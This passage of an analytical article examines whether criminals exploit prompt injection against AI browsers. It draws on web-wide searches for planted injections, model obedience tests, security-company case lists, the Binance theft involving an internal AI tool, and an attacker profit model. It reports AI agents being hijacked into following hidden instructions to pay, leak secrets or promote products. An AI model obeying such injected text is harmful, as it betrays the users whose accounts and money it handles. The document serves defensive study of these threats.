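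The contrast isn't absolute, because patching one buffer overflow doesn't remove the others in the same program, and Perplexity's first fix for Comet's file access failed because it was incomplete. But programmers can prevent all buffer overflows by using languages that check every length automatically, and nobody yet has an equivalent for prompt injection.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but argued that responding quickly could reduce the harm. Under its plan, when the automated attacker or OpenAI's monitoring finds a new technique, OpenAI trains the agent against it, adjusts the surrounding safeguards and starts the search again. It also studies real attackers' methods and feeds them into the same process.

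The maxim can hold for a class of vulnerabilities even when defences greatly reduce the harm. Suppose attackers find a new working technique 60 days, on average, after the maker fixes the last one. Users are exposed about 14% of the time if each fix takes 10 days, and about 3% if it takes 2. The faster fixes cut the harm by more than three-quarters, although the chance that attackers find at least one more technique within a year is over 99% in either case.

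Unlike the makers of ordinary software, who must wait for users to install a patch, OpenAI could give every Atlas user the retrained model at once. But a fast response requires a fix, and OpenAI had no easy one for Zenity's attack through a comment on X. OpenAI also has to notice an attack before it can respond. A technique that hijacks thousands of users will probably attract attention within days, but OpenAI may not notice if someone uses it only once, against a carefully chosen person.

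## What attackers have done to AI browsers so far

Researchers have hijacked AI browsers many times, but there is much less evidence that criminals have. Nearly all the evidence about real attackers concerns planted injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages, whether or not an agent ever reads them. A hijack happens only if an agent reads the instructions and follows them, and the user is harmed only if the agent then gives away, spends or destroys something that matters.

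### Google's search of the web

Google searched the public web for prompt injections to see whether attackers were using them, and published the results in April 2026. Google started from a version of the maxim: because research had confirmed that the attacks were possible, "we should expect real-world adversaries to exploit these vulnerabilities".

The search covered Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "if you are an AI". Most pages with these phrases are articles about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then classified each phrase as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

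Most of the remaining injections were not attempts at theft. Some were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Some site owners asked AI assistants to add useful context to summaries, and others told assistants to recommend their business over its rivals. Still others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes prompts that instructed an AI system to collect credentials and email them to the attacker. But Google concluded that its own example of data theft was an experiment, and thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. In 2025 researchers had published much better techniques for stealing data, but Google saw no significant use of them.

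Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts, and if they were small, such as 25 and 33, the increase could easily be chance. The increase was also in attempts, not successful hijacks.

### A count of planted injections

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They also looked for matches with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. After checking 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections. Some had more than one purpose:

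| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

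Only 13 injections sought data. Nine asked the AI system to reveal its hidden instructions, and the other four asked for secrets. Khodayari and colleagues think data theft mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to a company's records, rather than browsers.

Injections were also rare overall. The Common Crawl part of the search found them on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 of 24.8 million sites. Most were copied from standard texts, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections. The most common template was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers.

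More than 80% of the Common Crawl injections came from the site's own operator. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments or other text visitors had posted. Researchers used posted comments to hijack Comet and Atlas, so attackers could have done the same, but hardly anyone seems to have done so on the archived pages.

### Whether models obey what is out there

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response, for 5,200 runs in all.

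The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model recognized it as an injection. Closed-source models followed it in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). Models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text but only 0.2% in complete responses, probably because plain text lacks the code that shows a sentence was hidden from human readers. Some of the low rates are misleading, because models often failed on the longer formats before producing a usable summary.

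For most of the injections in the wild, a hijack means only that the user gets a useless summary.

These rates don't predict how often a skilled criminal would succeed, because the injections were mostly crude and Anthropic's tests with purpose-built attacks produced much higher rates. The models also only had to write a summary, so the results don't show whether an agent that obeyed the injected text would also open the user's email. An AI browser may have safeguards that the bare models lacked, or may be easier to mislead over a long task.

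### What the searches missed

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss an injection worded differently. A page like the BioShocking puzzle could probably go undetected. Khodayari and colleagues also searched only text, which excludes instructions hidden in images. A site can also show an injection to AI agents while sending Common Crawl a clean page.

Common Crawl also omits pages that require a login, most social media, and private email. Zenity hijacked Atlas through a comment on X and Claude through an email, and neither search would have found a criminal doing the same. Google says people have seen injections on social media, but it left them for a separate study.

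The data are also old, given how new AI browsers are. The archive that Khodayari and colleagues used dates from October 2025, the month OpenAI released Atlas, and Google's last one dates from four months later. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of some of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. Most of these injections therefore predate Atlas, and the people who wrote them may have had in mind the bots that copy web pages.

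### Cases that security companies collected

Security companies monitor their customers' traffic, so they can see more than a public archive contains. They also sell protection against malicious pages, so they profit when customers consider the threat urgent.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases of prompt injection on live websites and wrote that attackers were actively using the technique. Several would be dangerous to an AI browser with a saved payment method because they contained instructions for agents to subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal.

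The most elaborate attempt was a page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. Some were in invisible text, some in code that a program would have to decode, and some in several languages. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an AI ad reviewer in use. The people at risk were shoppers who might see the ad, whatever browser they used.

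Unit 42 ranks injections by what their author wanted, because it seldom knows whether they worked. Hidden text that says "delete your database" therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Such destructive commands made up 14.2% of the injections in Unit 42's data. The nearest category in the count by Khodayari and colleagues, which includes commands to delete files or databases, made up only 1%. Unit 42 may see more dangerous pages than Common Crawl saves, or it may classify jokes more severely than Khodayari and colleagues do.

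A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten examples found by the security company Forcepoint. One is the same $5,000 PayPal request, on a site that Unit 42 had already listed.

Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but the evidence for each case is the planted text, with no record of an agent obeying it. Some of the text does not look like the work of criminals. One page had instructions for AI systems to write a poem about corn instead of answering questions about its content, and another had instructions to keep repeating the word "cows". A third page may have been a puzzle, since it had a request for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

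Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, thinks identical wording on different sites suggests organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of copying, but no sign of coordination. People borrowing a well-known joke from one another would leave the same pattern.

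Page counts can also make a technique look more widespread than it is. Sewani says hidden instructions to send the user to another website are one of the most common patterns in the wild. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of a template with that purpose, all from a single site.

Some attacks look more like organized crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns aimed at AI agents. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Given that effort, they presumably expected to make money, unlike someone who hides a request for a poem.

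### Whether anyone has lost money

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal hijacking an AI browser and its user losing money, data or an account. News searches for victims turn up researchers' work instead. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) covers the BioShocking tests, and *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers the attack through browser extensions.

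This is only weak evidence that there have been no victims. A user whose agent forwarded a login code might never find out how the thief got in. The lists of exploited flaws are unlikely to include such attacks, because most of the weaknesses researchers have used against AI browsers have no CVE identifier.

Some users may also have suffered losses too small to report. If hidden text leads an agent to recommend a worse hotel, the user may be disappointed with the stay but has no reason to suspect an attack. Khodayari and colleagues counted over a hundred times as many attempts to promote something as attempts to steal data, so this kind of harm has probably already happened to someone.

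Whether attackers have exploited prompt injection in the wild therefore depends on the definition of "exploited". They clearly have if failed attempts count, as they do in the sensor records behind EPSS. But nobody has confirmed an attack that hijacked an AI browser and harmed a user.

### The Binance theft

The thieves who took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one company's AI tool, though it wasn't a browser. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Binance's account of how they did it.

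In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They invented a company, put him through several rounds of interviews and gave him a coding test that contained malware.

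On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves payments from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

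Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only new element of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. The attackers' other methods included a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and Segal said "none of it required a model".

Neither account attributes the AI step to prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have given the tool orders in his name. The theft still matters for AI browsers because it shows that capable attackers will use an AI tool with wide access once they can give it orders. It also shows how well older methods work. The attackers needed five months, but they got their first access by deceiving people, without having to plant text for an agent to read.

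### When a poisoned page pays

Herley's comparison of gain and cost helps explain why demonstrations have outrun known harm. A poisoned page costs about the same whether ten agents read it or ten thousand, so it is a scalable attack. Its expected profit is roughly:

visits × share of visits by agents × chance of a hijack × average gain per hijack − cost

Suppose a page costs $200 to build and promote, and gets 100,000 visits. An agent that reads it has a 1% chance of being hijacked, and each hijack earns the attacker $50 on average.

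| Share of visits by agents | Hijacks | Gain | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | $50 | −$150 |
| 0.4% | 4 | $200 | $0 |
| 1% | 10 | $500 | $300 |
| 10% | 100 | $5,000 | $4,800 |

As the number of users grows, attackers stand to gain more from an attack, while its cost stays almost the same. Attacks might therefore increase suddenly, even after a long quiet period. In this example, a criminal has no reason to build the page while agents make 0.3% of visits, but has a good reason once they make 1%.

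Better defences raise the share of visits that agents must make before an attacker breaks even. If a browser's maker cuts the chance of a hijack from 1% to 0.1%, that share rises to 4%. Google expects the balance to shift towards attackers, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to reduce their costs.

### Six explanations for the gap

If AI browsers have too few users to be worth attacking, attacks should grow as more people use agents, and the most popular products should be the first targets. This explanation fits the finding that most planted injections target bots that copy web pages, since those bots are probably much more likely than a person's agent to visit an ordinary page. But these studies don't measure how many people let an agent act in their accounts, so they can't show whether that number is near the break-even point for attackers.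 A shortage of users also can't explain the absence of known attacks on chosen individuals, because someone who wants one executive's email needs only that executive to use an AI browser.

Google's explanation is partly that hijacks were unreliable. Attackers considered prompt injection exotic and difficult, and AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions even after being compromised. If this explanation is right, criminals would focus on the browsers that are easiest to fool and lose interest in those that improve. They would also use the best techniques available, but Google found that they mostly hadn't copied published ones. Some criminals may have tested those techniques on their own machines and given up, which would leave no trace on the web. If they didn't, the crude injections suggest that few criminals have tried seriously.

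Criminals may also struggle to turn a hijacked agent into money, as they do with stolen bank passwords. Ordering goods instead requires a delivery address. If getting the money is the main obstacle, attackers should prefer schemes that avoid it, such as cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse, or free promotion for their own business. The evidence fits this prediction well, since promotion is far more common than data theft, and the two campaigns Zscaler reported involved a payment scam and a fake cryptocurrency service.

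Attacks on AI browsers may be rare because criminals have easier ways to reach the same accounts. Phishing works on people who have never used an AI browser, and the Binance thieves got in with a fake job. If this explanation is right, attacks on agents should stay rare while phishing is profitable, even if the number of users grows. They should increase when phishing gets harder, or when so many people let agents read their email that fewer see phishing messages themselves. If attacks are rare because agents have too few users, they should increase as agents become more popular. A year in which agents became much more popular while phishing remained profitable would help separate the two explanations.

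Attacks may already be happening unnoticed, since a hijacked agent's requests look like the user's own and the victim may blame a leaked password. If so, investigators should find cases that date back months. Large-scale theft through ordinary web pages would be hard to hide, because the planted text must be where agents can read it, and two searches of the web found very little such text. Theft through emails, private messages or pages that only agents can see could more easily have escaped notice.

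Researchers could test this with decoys, as VulnCheck did with vulnerable copies of OpenEMR. They could give AI browsers fake email and payment accounts, have them read spam and visit suspicious pages, and record what the browsers do. A stolen decoy password would be evidence that a real attacker had hijacked a browser, which searches for planted text can't provide.

Finally, criminals may not have had enough time. If so, attacks should increase as techniques spread, even if agents become no more popular and no easier to fool. SQL injection took more than a decade to peak. Lack of time is a good explanation for the results of the two web searches, whose data end four months after Atlas was released. It is a weaker explanation for the absence of known victims in December 2026, more than sixteen months after Brave reported its first attack on Comet to Perplexity. However, criminals have had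 only four months to study Zenity's more powerful attacks.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and their effects multiply in the profit formula. If the number of agents visiting a page, the share of hijacks that work and the gain from each successful hijack all halve, the total gain falls to an eighth. For large-scale theft, the best-supported explanations are easier alternatives and the difficulty of getting paid, because they also explain what attackers have been doing instead. For attacks on a few chosen people, poor detection is at least as likely an explanation, and the lack of known victims is much less reassuring.
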